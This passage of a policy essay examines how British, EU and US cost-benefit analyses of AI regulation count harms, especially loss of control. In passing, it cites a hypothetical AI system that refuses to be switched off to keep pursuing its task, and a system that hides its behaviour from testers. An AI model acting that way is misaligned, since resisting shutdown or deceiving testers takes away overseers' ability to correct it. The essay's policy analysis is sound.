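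Delay can also make people less safe from AI itself. Google added language models to its tools for finding bugs in open-source software, and they discovered vulnerabilities more effectively than older methods. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if governments or developers make models useless for such work, defenders lose a good tool and determined attackers train their own models.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues treat the small size of Europe's technology industry as a prime example of the harm precaution does, though Bradford's account of Europe's capital markets and bankruptcy laws makes that a weak example. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the choice between regulation and innovation as a "false tradeoff", and they give examples of rules that sped up adoption. An American law of 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped online commerce, and federal rules on small drones in 2016 led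 to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. They object to crude rules, such as a law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" and so puts software that merely reads scanned forms in the same category as software that decides claims.

An honest impact assessment would include the harm done by delay. But the driverless car is an unusually favorable example, because companies drove the cars under permits while regulators watched the results. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves credit regulation with a small but helpful role. Cruise, which expanded more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. The case shows that regulators should let a technology spread once it has a good record. It is weak evidence about a system so powerful that its first serious failure might leave no chance to recover. Delay is also easier to reverse than a disaster,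 as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, although the lives lost during the delay can't be restored.

### Learning from ordinary failures

Officials who regulate only observable failures might still reduce the larger risks. Kasirzadeh argues that safety engineering has always developed this way. Early aircraft inspections, for example, grew over decades into strict airworthiness rules as engineers learned from each failure. Kasirzadeh would start with tests of whether attackers can manipulate AI systems in critical uses and a confidential database of near misses like aviation's. Regulators who ran these programs would gain staff, data and habits they could later use against worse dangers.

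Much research already fits this pattern. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety from before November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. The review shows that the field is broader than its public image, but it doesn't show that researchers divided their effort correctly, since they may have studied ordinary failures partly because those were easier to study.

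Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. Hospitals can fix weaknesses in their computer systems, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests. These defenses work against human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to work against misaligned AI too. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and wrote that it must become central. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives another reason to work on present harms, which is that the political and social damage AI does now could worsen other threats to humanity's survival.

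The analogy with aviation does not fully cover large-scale loss of control, which might leave nobody able to investigate. Engineers learned from crashes because each one destroyed a single aircraft and left the industry and the investigators intact. Experience with small failures would still help if the large ones had similar causes, but a database of faulty loan decisions would probably teach regulators little about a system that hides its behavior from testers.

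Resilience can also conflict with control. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals by whether they would help however AI develops. Early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection would. Releasing powerful models openly might not, because it spreads power among many people but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They still cautiously recommend such measures and say that governments should be ready to change course. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely would reasonably reject open release, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

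The benefits of resilience are also hard to measure, because they too are harms that never happen. Kapoor and Narayanan blame governments' neglect of resilience mainly on the number of agencies that have to cooperate. A strict rule that governments act only on measured benefits could make this neglect worse.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think attention is distorted the other way, with governments hearing too much about extinction and too little about the harms AI does now. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote the linguist Emily Bender, who called warnings of extinction a media stunt that distracts people from actual harms. After another round of warnings in September 2026, Sinha wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI.

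*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this charge into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But a simpler explanation could be that the release of ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

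In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate risks than existential ones.

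This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias. But the experiments measured what people said after reading headlines, not how officials divide their time. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, also concludes that the effect on funding and regulators' attention is still an open question.

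Although a survey participant can worry about two risks at once, an agency may have to choose between them, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it dropped bias as a focus.

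## What Britain's 2023 impact assessment counted

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote its 2023 assessment for a consultation, while the details of the policy were still undecided. The department warned that it could not yet estimate the effects accurately, and that it had included some poorly supported figures to show how it proposed to measure them. The assessment is still the fullest British attempt to estimate the effects of AI regulation in money. Officials published most of their calculations, so readers can see which guesses they were willing to make.

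### Three options and their totals

Officials compared three options with a baseline in which Britain did nothing and the EU passed its AI Act as first drafted in April 2021. Under option 1, existing regulators would follow advisory principles. Under option 2, they would have a legal duty to consider those principles, and a new central team would monitor risks and coordinate their work. Neither option would place new legal obligations on businesses. Option 3 would copy the draft EU law, with a single AI regulator, bans on some uses and mandatory checks on high-risk systems.

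| Option | Costs over ten years | Monetised benefits | Net present value | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advisory principles | £203.4m | £35.9m | −£167.6m | Low |
| 2. Legal duty and central team | £387.0m | £35.9m | −£351.1m | Medium |
| 3. Central regulator | £7,566.7m | £56.7m | −£7,510.1m | High |

Doing nothing was the best policy on these totals. The more harm officials expected an option to prevent, the worse its net present value was.

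The cost estimates are less certain than they look. Compliance by businesses makes up £201.9 million of the cost of option 2. Officials started with option 3, using an EU study's estimates of about £37,000 for each high-risk system and £3,300 for each lower-risk system that interacts with people. They then assumed that options 1 and 2 would cost a tenth as much per system. They also assumed that 80% of the firms that make AI, and 10% of the firms that only use it, would act in response to option 2. They wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" beside both percentages.

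Other costs were easier to calculate. Officials estimated that reading 60 pages would cost a small AI firm £109, assuming one employee at £36.45 an hour took three minutes a page. Masur and Posner describe cost estimates as simple accounting, which fits the £109 much better than the £201.9 million.

Officials counted £48.4 million of lost profits under option 2, in case regulators used existing law to stop some products, but described the wider effects on innovation and investment without putting a value on them. Early in the document, they wrote that governments "must balance a trade-off between innovation and risk management", and this tradeoff was part of their argument for a light policy. When they examined innovation directly, they found that neither theory nor evidence settled whether regulation helps or harms it, and they called the net effect of their own options unclear.

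### How trust became £35.9 million

The only monetised benefit is extra profit for AI companies. Officials reasoned that regulation would make people trust AI more, so they would buy more of it and share more data with it. For options 1 and 2, they calculated the effect on consumer spending in 2023 as:

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

The 0.05 is the expected rise in trust, in points on a five-point scale. The 40% is two out of five, because the research behind the model covered five kinds of risk that worry shoppers and officials thought AI regulation would affect two of them, social and security risk. The 0.12 means that when perceived risk improves by one point, people's intention to buy rises by about 12%. AI companies' expected revenue for the year was £11,232 million, and officials assumed the companies would keep 10% of any extra sales as profit.

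Multiplying the first three numbers gives a 0.24% rise in sales, or about £27 million, of which a tenth is profit. A similar calculation for data sharing added £0.1 million. Over ten years in a growing market, the two effects came to £35.9 million.

The department took this model from Frontier Economics, a consultancy it had hired. The firm's *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) traces the 0.12 to a paper on online shopping that used a panel of consumers in Pakistan. The points for trust came from conversations with experts and a few interviews. Frontier Economics acknowledged both weaknesses and recommended new research in Britain. The department used both figures but gave them a red rating, its lowest level of confidence.

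The way Frontier Economics scored trust matters more for safety than the weakness of the data. It gave transparency rules a score of 0.5, because consumers would notice them, and a ban on certain systems 0.25. It gave zero to conformity assessments, which check whether a high-risk system meets the rules before it goes on sale, because most people would never hear of them. It then weighted each score by the share of the market affected and averaged the results. For a central regulator like the one in option 3, the average across six measures was 0.08.

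Conformity assessments score zero, which lowers the average. If a government dropped them and kept every other measure, the average would rise from about 0.081 to 0.097, and the monetised benefit would rise by a fifth. This was presumably unintended, but it means that a test that kept a dangerous system off the market, without customers finding out, would slightly reduce the total benefit. Officials did mention a serious AI accident in this part of the analysis, as an event that might lead to boycotts and weaken demand.

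### What reduced harm was worth

The department scored the reduction in harm as low, medium or high without giving a range for each score, so "high" could mean £50 million or £50 billion. Officials explained that AI causes many kinds of harm, that each depends on how people use the system, and that researchers have not put a monetary value on many of them, such as bias. In its earlier study, Frontier Economics had called the prevention of harm a key benefit of regulation but could not quantify it, and had cautioned that it was "tempting to only look at the quantitative analysis".

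Officials did attempt one illustrative figure, for discrimination, the consumer harm that Frontier Economics had found people mentioned most often. An economics consultancy had estimated in 2018 that workplace discrimination cost the British economy £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that, and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be:

£127 billion × 1% × 10% = £127 million

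The department reported this as roughly £100 million and left it out of the total. Both percentages are assumptions. Officials also couldn't say what period the £127 billion covered, because the original report was no longer online. A yearly benefit of £100 million would be worth about £830 million over ten years, more than twice the cost of option 2, while a single benefit of £100 million would cover less than a third of option 2's shortfall.

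Discrimination was easier to quantify than most harms. Besides the 2018 estimate, officials could cite the compensation scale for hurt feelings in discrimination claims, which ran from £900 for a minor incident to £42,900 for a serious one. This supports the view that analysts are drawn to harms with records. But discrimination, a near-term harm, got no advantage in the final total.

Officials also left a much larger figure that favored business out of the total. They estimated that clearer rules might increase British spending on AI by £2 billion to £4 billion a year. They had a good reason to exclude this, since extra spending is not the same as a net benefit. But the exclusion makes it hard to argue that they left out uncertain figures only when those figures helped the case for safety.

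For the next version of the assessment, the department planned to measure some of the harm properly, through an experiment on how ranking and recommendation algorithms affect online shoppers' choices. Critics would predict this if agencies build up expertise in harms they can already study, but one experiment is weak evidence that agencies do so.

### Where existential risk went

The assessment discusses existential risk early, as one of the externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people who neither supply nor use a product. In paragraphs 28 to 31, officials describe two ways artificial general intelligence might cause a disaster. Someone could program it to do something devastating, or it could pursue a beneficial goal by a destructive method. One of their examples, a system that refuses to be turned off because this would interfere with its task, is a loss-of-control risk,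 though they don't use that term. They conclude that it is "prudent and sensible" to build the capacity to regulate such risks.

They did not return to the subject:

- The chapter on harms that the policy would tackle covers addictive video feeds, deepfakes and pricing algorithms that learn to collude, but not artificial general intelligence.
- The chapter on benefits does not mention existential risk, even under reduced harm.
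- A list of eight risks to the analysis includes "New AI related risks", but the worry is that they could make the policy and the analysis out of date.
- The sensitivity tests, which show how the totals change under different assumptions, vary the number of firms affected, the number of AI systems per firm, the share of systems that are high-risk and the growth in demand. None of them varies the amount of harm.
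- The monitoring plan would track the share of citizens who had experienced harm from AI, for which no data existed. Such a survey would be of little use for a catastrophe that had not happened yet.

The total does include the cost of building some of the capacity that officials had called prudent. Option 2's central team would have had 50 staff and cost £5.8 million a year, and its many tasks in the white paper included monitoring existential risk. The assessment includes the team's cost but not the benefit of any reduction in that risk.

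Leaving catastrophe out of the total is defensible, because a team that mostly monitors risks might barely change the probability of one, and nobody could have said by how much. But officials could have given a separate estimate, using assumptions like those they made for discrimination, where they assumed that AI caused 1% of the problem and that regulation would prevent a tenth of that share. The estimate would have been just as arbitrary, but ministers would have seen what they had to believe for the risk to matter.

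The omission may also have affected how officials judged delay. They acknowledged that legislation would lag behind new risks under option 2, but called this "on balance acceptable" because rigid rules would be inappropriate before a fuller analysis of the risks. That judgment is sensible for a biased lending model but much less convincing for the system they had described fifteen pages earlier, which would prevent anyone from turning it off. They did not discuss whether the same delay would be acceptable in that case.

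### Why the government preferred an option with a loss

Officials preferred option 2 even though doing nothing had a better total. They also preferred it to option 1, which had the same monetised benefit and cost £183.6 million less. Only effects outside the total could have justified choosing option 2 over option 1, so the choice is good evidence against the claim that governments ignore benefits they cannot price.

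The choice of Option 2 is weaker evidence that officials gave much weight to safety. Option 2 scored "medium" instead of "low" both for reducing harm and for giving businesses clear and consistent rules. The department praised it for both, and readers can't tell from the document how much each one counted. Officials never mentioned existential risk when they explained their choice, so it may have played no part.

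Officials' treatment of option 3 fits the critics' account better. They expected it to reduce harm the most, but rejected it largely because of the burden on business. They then used the uncertainty in their cost estimates as a further argument against it. In one test, they raised the assumed share of high-risk systems from about 8% to 33%, the share suggested by a survey of companies, and option 3's net present value fell to −£21.9 billion. They ran no equivalent test of how much harm option 3 might prevent if AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected, so uncertainty counted only against the stricter rules.

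Officials may still have been right to reject option 3. Its estimated cost of £7.6 billion was nearly twenty times that of option 2, and they had other objections. For example, they considered it inflexible, pointing out that ChatGPT did not exist when the EU first proposed its rules. But the assessment estimated the costs in pounds and tested the estimate under several assumptions, while describing the extra protection only as "high", so readers could not easily judge whether the protection was worth the money.

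Option 2's net present value also stayed negative in the tests. It ranged from −£260.6 million, if fewer firms responded, to −£785.9 million, if a third of systems were high-risk. Even when officials more than tripled the benefit from trust, it was −£265.4 million. On any of these assumptions, the case for option 2, the government's own policy, depended on benefits that officials had not valued in money.

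### Scrutiny and later assessments

The assessment's cover has a reference number from the Regulatory Policy Committee, but the space for the committee's opinion is empty. It is unclear whether the committee ever issued one. Its opinions on two other digital laws suggest that any rating would not have depended on how the assessment treated harm.

One of these laws, the Online Safety Act, requires internet platforms to protect their users from harmful content. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Online Safety Act 2023 RPC opinion* bases its rating only on the estimate of direct costs to business and the analysis of small firms. The department gave an indicative cost to business of £263 million a year, but the law's overall net present value is listed as "Not quantified". Parliament still passed the law, so the missing total did not stop ministers from regulating a harm that had plenty of public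 attention.

The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2024) used the same narrow basis for its rating, but the figures were very different. The bill, which was not specifically about AI, was expected to save businesses £208.5 million a year. Its overall net present value was almost £10 billion, of which £4.4 billion would go to business. Officials can evidently count large benefits to the rest of society when they have a way to price them.

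In the 2023 assessment, the government promised a final version with better estimates before it gave regulators a new legal duty. By late 2026, it appears to have published neither that version nor an assessment of a general AI bill. The government had planned to start without the duty, and to drop it if monitoring showed that the principles worked without it, so it could put much of the policy into practice without revising its estimates.

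A later British assessment deals directly with AI, but its subject is copyright. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the government had to publish a report and an impact assessment on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026. It published them that month, after commissioning a cost-benefit analysis of the effects up to 2035. Much of the dispute is about whether money should go to creators or to AI developers, which economists can study using existing markets. Critics of the tradeoff framing would expect governments to assess a near-term and fairly countable issue like this one. But ministers were required to assess copyright, so the fact that they did so ahead of loss of control is not good evidence that they chose it because it was easy to measure.

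## What the European Union's assessments counted

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act estimated that complying with the rules would cost firms €6,000 to €7,000 for each high-risk application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 where an outside body had to check it. This is far less than the £37,000 per high-risk system that British officials later assumed. The Commission put no value on the harm the law would prevent. A summary table in its draft lists "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as the first benefit and marks it "not quantifiable".

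Officials considered a voluntary label, separate laws for particular uses of AI, binding rules for high-risk applications, and binding rules for all AI. They chose binding rules for high-risk applications, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. They argued that mistrust would slow the development of AI in Europe, so safer AI would also sell better. Unlike British officials, they mostly did not present safety as something to trade against innovation. Their assessment still measured safety benefits no better than the British one did, which suggests that the tradeoff framing is not the main reason those benefits go unmeasured.

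### From working hours to €500 million

The cost figures come from the Standard Cost Model, a common way to estimate the burden of a regulation. Analysts list the tasks a rule requires, estimate the hours each one takes, and multiply by an hourly wage. For the AI Act, they took the hours from a reference table by the Normenkontrollrat, which checks the cost of German laws, and the wages from the EU's statistics office. They applied both to an average AI system, which they assumed cost €170,000 to develop.

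| Requirement | Cost per application | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Developers |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Developers |
| Providing information | €3,627 | Developers |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Only developers without standard business procedures |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Firms using the system |

The Commission built its estimate on the first three rows, which add up to €10,780. It assumed that developers would do about a third of this work without a law. That left €6,000 to €7,000, which officials treated as 4% to 5% of the cost of development. They then calculated the total for 2025:

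€65 billion × 4–5% × 5–15% ≈ €100 million to €500 million

AI investment in the EU is €65 billion at a high estimate. Between 5% and 15% of applications would count as high-risk. Verification would add about €100 million.

The total depends heavily on that last percentage, which was a guess, even though the table gives figures to the nearest euro. Legislators had not yet agreed on a list of high-risk applications, so officials reasoned that a category meant for exceptional cases should be small. They called the result a maximum, since firms with risky products would probably take more care than average anyway.

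Officials quoted an earlier study's estimate that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. As in Britain, the quantified benefit was economic growth.

### The €31 billion estimate

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a branch of the American think tank ITIF, estimated that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It used the Commission's assessment, and most of the gap comes from two choices. The Center counted all five requirements in the table, which together cost €29,277, or 17% of the price of an average system. It also applied that rate to AI investment in general, although most AI would not be high-risk. At 17%, the cost on €65 billion of investment is about €11 billion for 2025 alone.

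Andrea Renda and other researchers at the think tank CEPS, who had worked on the Commission's supporting study, objected to both choices. They pointed out that a firm would face the full 17% only if it met none of the requirements already, and that the costs would apply only to high-risk systems. The second objection matters more, because if 5% to 15% of applications are high-risk, the €11 billion falls to between €550 million and €1.7 billion, even if no firm already meets any of the requirements.

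The Center still had a reasonable point about the length of the high-risk list, which covered hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. With a high-risk share of 33%, which British officials later tested, the Commission's method gives about €1 billion a year, at least double its published maximum.

The ITIF estimate also left out deterred investment, slower digitisation and the emigration of entrepreneurs, because the Center thought these couldn't be quantified. So even a critic's estimate of the Act's cost had no figure for lost innovation, presumably the effect the Center cared about most.

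### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked for

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed the Commission's draft at a meeting in December 2020 and gave it a negative opinion, the first of two (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). The Board found that officials had not explained how the law would fit with planned liability rules, had described the options in too little detail, and had not shown how large the costs would be for the applications the law covered. It also worried that fixed costs might keep small firms out of the market.

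Much of this concerned business, but the Board also asked how officials could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, keep adapting and behave unpredictably. That question is relevant to loss of control, whether or not the Board had that in mind. The Board also wanted officials to justify the list of high-risk systems and define success.

Officials submitted a new draft in February 2021, and the Board approved it the next month. The Board's one remaining criticism was about the cost figures. It asked for their sources and for the reasons they differed from those in the supporting study.

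The Regulatory Scrutiny Board attached the draft's table of four benefits. None of the benefits has a number, and the Board did not ask for one in either of its opinions. In notes under the table, officials wrote that they could in theory calculate the value of greater trust with much more data or many assumptions, which is roughly what the British later did. They described the value of fewer risks to safety and rights as impossible to calculate. This is plausible for an insult to someone's dignity, but much less so for a worker injured by a robot, since governments routinely put a value on injuries and deaths.

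The opinions are fairly good evidence that the Board pressed harder for better analysis of costs than of benefits. However, it sent some technical comments privately, and these may have covered harm.

### Why loss of control did not fit

In its published assessment, the European Commission describes three safety risks that come from the nature of AI. Biased training data might lead a medical system to misdiagnose patients. An unexpected situation on the road might confuse a self-driving car. An autonomous system might cause "negative side effects", such as damage or injury by an industrial robot programmed to maximise its work rate. The Commission also lists four kinds of attack, such as tampering with training data.

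This list omits loss of control. The robot example comes closest, because the harm follows from the goal its designers gave it, but the owner could presumably switch it off and reprogram it. The discussion is narrower than the British assessment's, which described a system that resists being turned off.

The Commission proposed two ways to identify high-risk systems. The first would cover AI used as a safety component in products that already need an outside check, such as some machinery. For other systems, officials used ten criteria to screen a large pool of uses, starting with 132 collected by an international standards body. The criteria included how many people a system could harm, whether anyone could reverse the outcome, and whether the system had caused harm or raised "significant concerns" that it would.

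EU officials proposed binding rules although they acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce because nobody collected it systematically. This is evidence against the claim that governments regulate only what they can already measure. The harms the officials had in mind were still mostly near-term ones, such as discrimination in hiring.

Loss of control was also a poor fit because the Commission judged each system by its intended use, and nobody intends a system to escape human direction. A general-purpose model, which can write software, answer medical questions and run other programs, has no single use to judge. A list of uses can therefore miss dangers that come from a model's capabilities.

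Officials considered making developers assess the risks of their own systems under general criteria. They recognised that this might catch dangers their list had missed, but rejected it because firms would face higher costs and would not know whether the law applied to them. This is the clearest case in the assessment of officials giving up some ability to find unfamiliar risks in order to reduce the burden on business.

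### How systemic risk entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, added some in its negotiating position of December 2022, a few days after the release of ChatGPT. It wanted the Commission to carry out a detailed impact assessment before deciding how the high-risk requirements should apply to such systems. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. That December, negotiators agreed on a third approach, which did not include the impact assessment the Council had wanted.

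Under the final AI Act, all developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems controlling models that do not do what people intended. The duties have applied since August 2025, and a code of practice helps developers comply.

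The 2021 assessment did not cover the systemic-risk duties, which did not exist when the Commission wrote it. Parliament and the Council may assess their own substantial amendments, but neither appears to have published an impact assessment of the one that added these duties. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which supports its later proposal to amend the Act, acknowledges that the original assessment missed duties added in negotiations. Its main example is AI literacy, the duty to make sure staff understand the AI they work with. It estimates the cost of that duty, but not the costs or benefits of the systemic-risk duties.

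The EU therefore legislated against loss of control without anyone giving the risk a monetary value. This is strong evidence that lawmakers can act on a risk without such a figure. But the duties did not go through the stage where the missing figure would have mattered most. If the Commission had proposed them in 2021, the scrutiny board would probably have seen a cost per model next to another benefit marked "not quantifiable", and nobody can know whether the duties would have survived.

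### Counting the savings from delay

By 2025 the Commission had promised to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2030. As part of this effort, it proposed a package of AI Act amendments, the AI omnibus, in November 2025.

The package would delay the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready, up to a final deadline. Firms would no longer have an AI-literacy duty, and governments would instead have to encourage training. Firms would also no longer have to register a system used in a high-risk area if they had concluded that the system itself was not high-risk. The European Commission estimated the yearly savings as follows.

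| Change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| No literacy duty on firms | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Later high-risk rules | 34% × €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Central supervision | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Less paperwork for mid-sized firms | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Fewer registrations | 1,485 firms × €100 | €148,500 |
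| **Total** | | **€297.2–433.2 million** |

Between half and three-quarters of the total depends on the estimate that each firm would save €1,000 on AI literacy. Officials based this loosely on a survey in which 36% of respondents put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year. They chose a lower figure because large companies were overrepresented and many firms would train their staff anyway. The adjustment makes sense, but €500 or €2,000 would have been about as easy to defend.

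The 34% comes from the same survey, in which companies estimated how much more they would pay to comply without technical standards. Two-fifths of them could not give a figure. The average comes to 34% only if the officials counted these companies as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57% and the estimated saving to between €113 million and €340 million, so the officials' assumption weakened their case for delay.

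The €200 million to €600 million in the same row is the Commission's 2021 estimate of compliance and verification costs. The estimate was rough, based on a guess about the number of high-risk systems, and four years later it became part of the evidence for delaying the rules. Officials had no 2021 estimate of prevented harm to compare with it. This supports the critics' claim that agencies build up data on what they have already counted, though in this case the data were about costs.

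Officials expected the Act's effect on safety to stay the same because the amendments did not change which systems it covered or what it required of them. But a safety rule does not protect anyone until it applies. Officials acknowledged this problem for fundamental rights, accepting that protection would come later and calling the delay proportionate. They estimated that registering a system takes 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, but not how many people would go without protection or for how long.

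Officials had a serious argument for the delay. Without standards or national authorities, they warned, the rules might be unworkable or extremely expensive. Rules that firms do not know how to follow and nobody enforces would probably prevent little harm, so delaying them might do little harm. Officials could have said how much harm the savings would justify.

### Were there really no options to compare?

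The Commission skipped a full impact assessment of the omnibus partly because it considered the amendments technical. It also argued in its proposal that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) disputes this. The Berlin think tank argues that officials could at least have compared the amendments with leaving the law unchanged and examined how the delay would affect the people the high-risk rules were supposed to protect. It calls the published figures an estimate of savings, not a cost-benefit analysis. Fewer registrations would save firms €100 each, for example, but might make it harder for authorities to find systems that firms had wrongly exempted. Governments would also have to pay for the training they were supposed to encourage.

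The Jacques Delors Centre notes that, under the Commission's own guidance, officials who estimate savings should also assess benefits and indirect costs. The European Ombudsman made a preliminary finding of maladministration in how the Commission had prepared an earlier omnibus on sustainability rules.

The negotiations also showed that other options existed. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), firms must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee a particular level. They must still register the exempted systems, using a simpler form, because legislators considered registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The Commission had estimated savings of €222.75 million and €148,500 from changes that legislators made only in part.

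Legislators also replaced the Commission's flexible start for the high-risk rules with fixed dates. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Firms had expected to comply in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first old deadline.

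The final law also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with some limits on when a developer is liable. The Commission had not proposed this ban, so its estimates did not include it. Legislators were willing to add a burden to a law meant to reduce burdens when the harm was recent and highly visible.

Legislators postponed rules on hiring, credit and medical devices, which deal mostly with nearer and more familiar harms, but not the systemic-risk duties. Those duties would have been an obvious target if the pressure to cut burdens mainly threatened rules on risks that nobody had measured. This is only modest evidence against the critics, because the missing standards explain much of the choice of what to postpone. But it shows that a government can cut regulation in the name of innovation and keep its rules on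 loss of control.

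## How American rules on cost-benefit analysis treat AI and catastrophe

American agencies assess new rules under Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993. Unless a statute requires otherwise, an agency may issue a rule only after a reasoned determination that the rule's benefits justify its costs. The benefits don't have to exceed the costs in dollars, so an agency can in principle adopt a rule whose main benefit has no price.

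Rules with large economic effects get the fullest analysis. *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* (Graham, 2004) describes these as rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. Benefits count as effects, so a cheap rule that prevented an expensive disaster might qualify. But if an agency can't estimate the benefit, it can count only the cost, and a rule that cost AI developers $20 million a year would fall well below the threshold.

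### Two versions of Circular A-4

The White House budget office issued Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, in September 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. The table draws on accounts of the changes in Cordes (2026), *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, and in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

| | 2003 version | 2023 version |
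|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7%, with a lower rate as an extra test for effects on future generations | 2% by default, falling for distant effects |
| Effects abroad | Reported separately from effects on Americans | Often included in the main analysis |
| Who gains and who loses | Described | Described, and sometimes weighted by income |
| Catastrophe | No separate guidance | In the draft, a footnote on costs to future generations |

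Under both versions, agencies should put a money value on the effects they can and describe the rest. The economist Kenkel objected that the 2023 draft departed from standard practice in several ways, including how it treated effects without a money value. Under the 2003 version, agencies should also formally analyze the probabilities when a rule's annual effects reach $1 billion. Officials lack those probabilities for a rule on loss of control of AI. The 2023 draft encouraged agencies to compare several models, which helps only if those models exist.

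The change in discount rates was larger. The present value of avoiding a $1 billion loss depends on when the loss would happen:

| Loss avoided | At 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $508 million | $744 million | $820 million |
| In 50 years | $34 million | $228 million | $372 million |
| In 100 years | $1.2 million | $52 million | $138 million |

Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the present value of a loss a century away by about 120, but raises the present value of a loss ten years away by only about 60%. The choice of rate therefore matters less to people who expect a loss of control over AI within a decade than to people worried about climate change, at least if the damage is brief. The rate matters more if the damage is permanent. A loss of $1 billion every year forever is worth about $14 billion today at 7% and $50 billion at 2%.

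Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, agreed that a default discount rate of 7% was too high but thought the draft's 1.7% was too low. The 1.7% came from a period when monetary policy had deliberately held interest rates down. Cordes suggested about 3%, with lower and higher rates as alternatives. The final version used 2%.

The 2023 version of Circular A-4 was in force for less than a year. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), agencies had to use it for proposed rules from 1 March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it, and on 12 February the office reinstated the 2003 text. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced the matching guidance on federal spending programs with a version from 1992. A White House list of the budget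 office's memoranda up to late June 2026 contains no new Circular A-4, so the 2003 version still appears to apply.

### Proposals to bring catastrophe in

Before the 2023 revision, Phillips-Robins (2022) found in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned or hostile general AI, preventing bioterrorist attacks, or mitigating pandemics.

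The finding still appears to hold for AI in late 2026. The closest federal attempt to regulate the most advanced models, a 2024 Commerce Department proposal, did not estimate the value of preventing a loss of control. This is only modest evidence that the method is at fault, because agencies have proposed so few rules on advanced AI that there is almost nothing to assess.

Phillips-Robins suggested three remedies. The first is to amend Circular A-4 to direct agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of policies on catastrophic risk, and also to make a case for them in words. The second is a set of non-binding principles encouraging each agency to keep a register of such risks and not to ignore one merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. The third is an executive order requiring agencies to send OIRA an annual plan with expert estimates of the relevant risks and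 proposals for reducing them.

Making the case for a rule in words guards against Pascal's mugging, in which an enormous imagined loss can justify almost any rule. But Phillips-Robins opposes replacing the calculation with a principle that governments should always guard against the worst case. Suppose trials show that a heart drug is safe and would save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that they missed a serious long-term problem. A regulator who looked only at the worst case would have to reject the drug. With AI, the worst case could come from either allowing or banning it, since a ban might prevent a disaster or prevent the discovery of cures.

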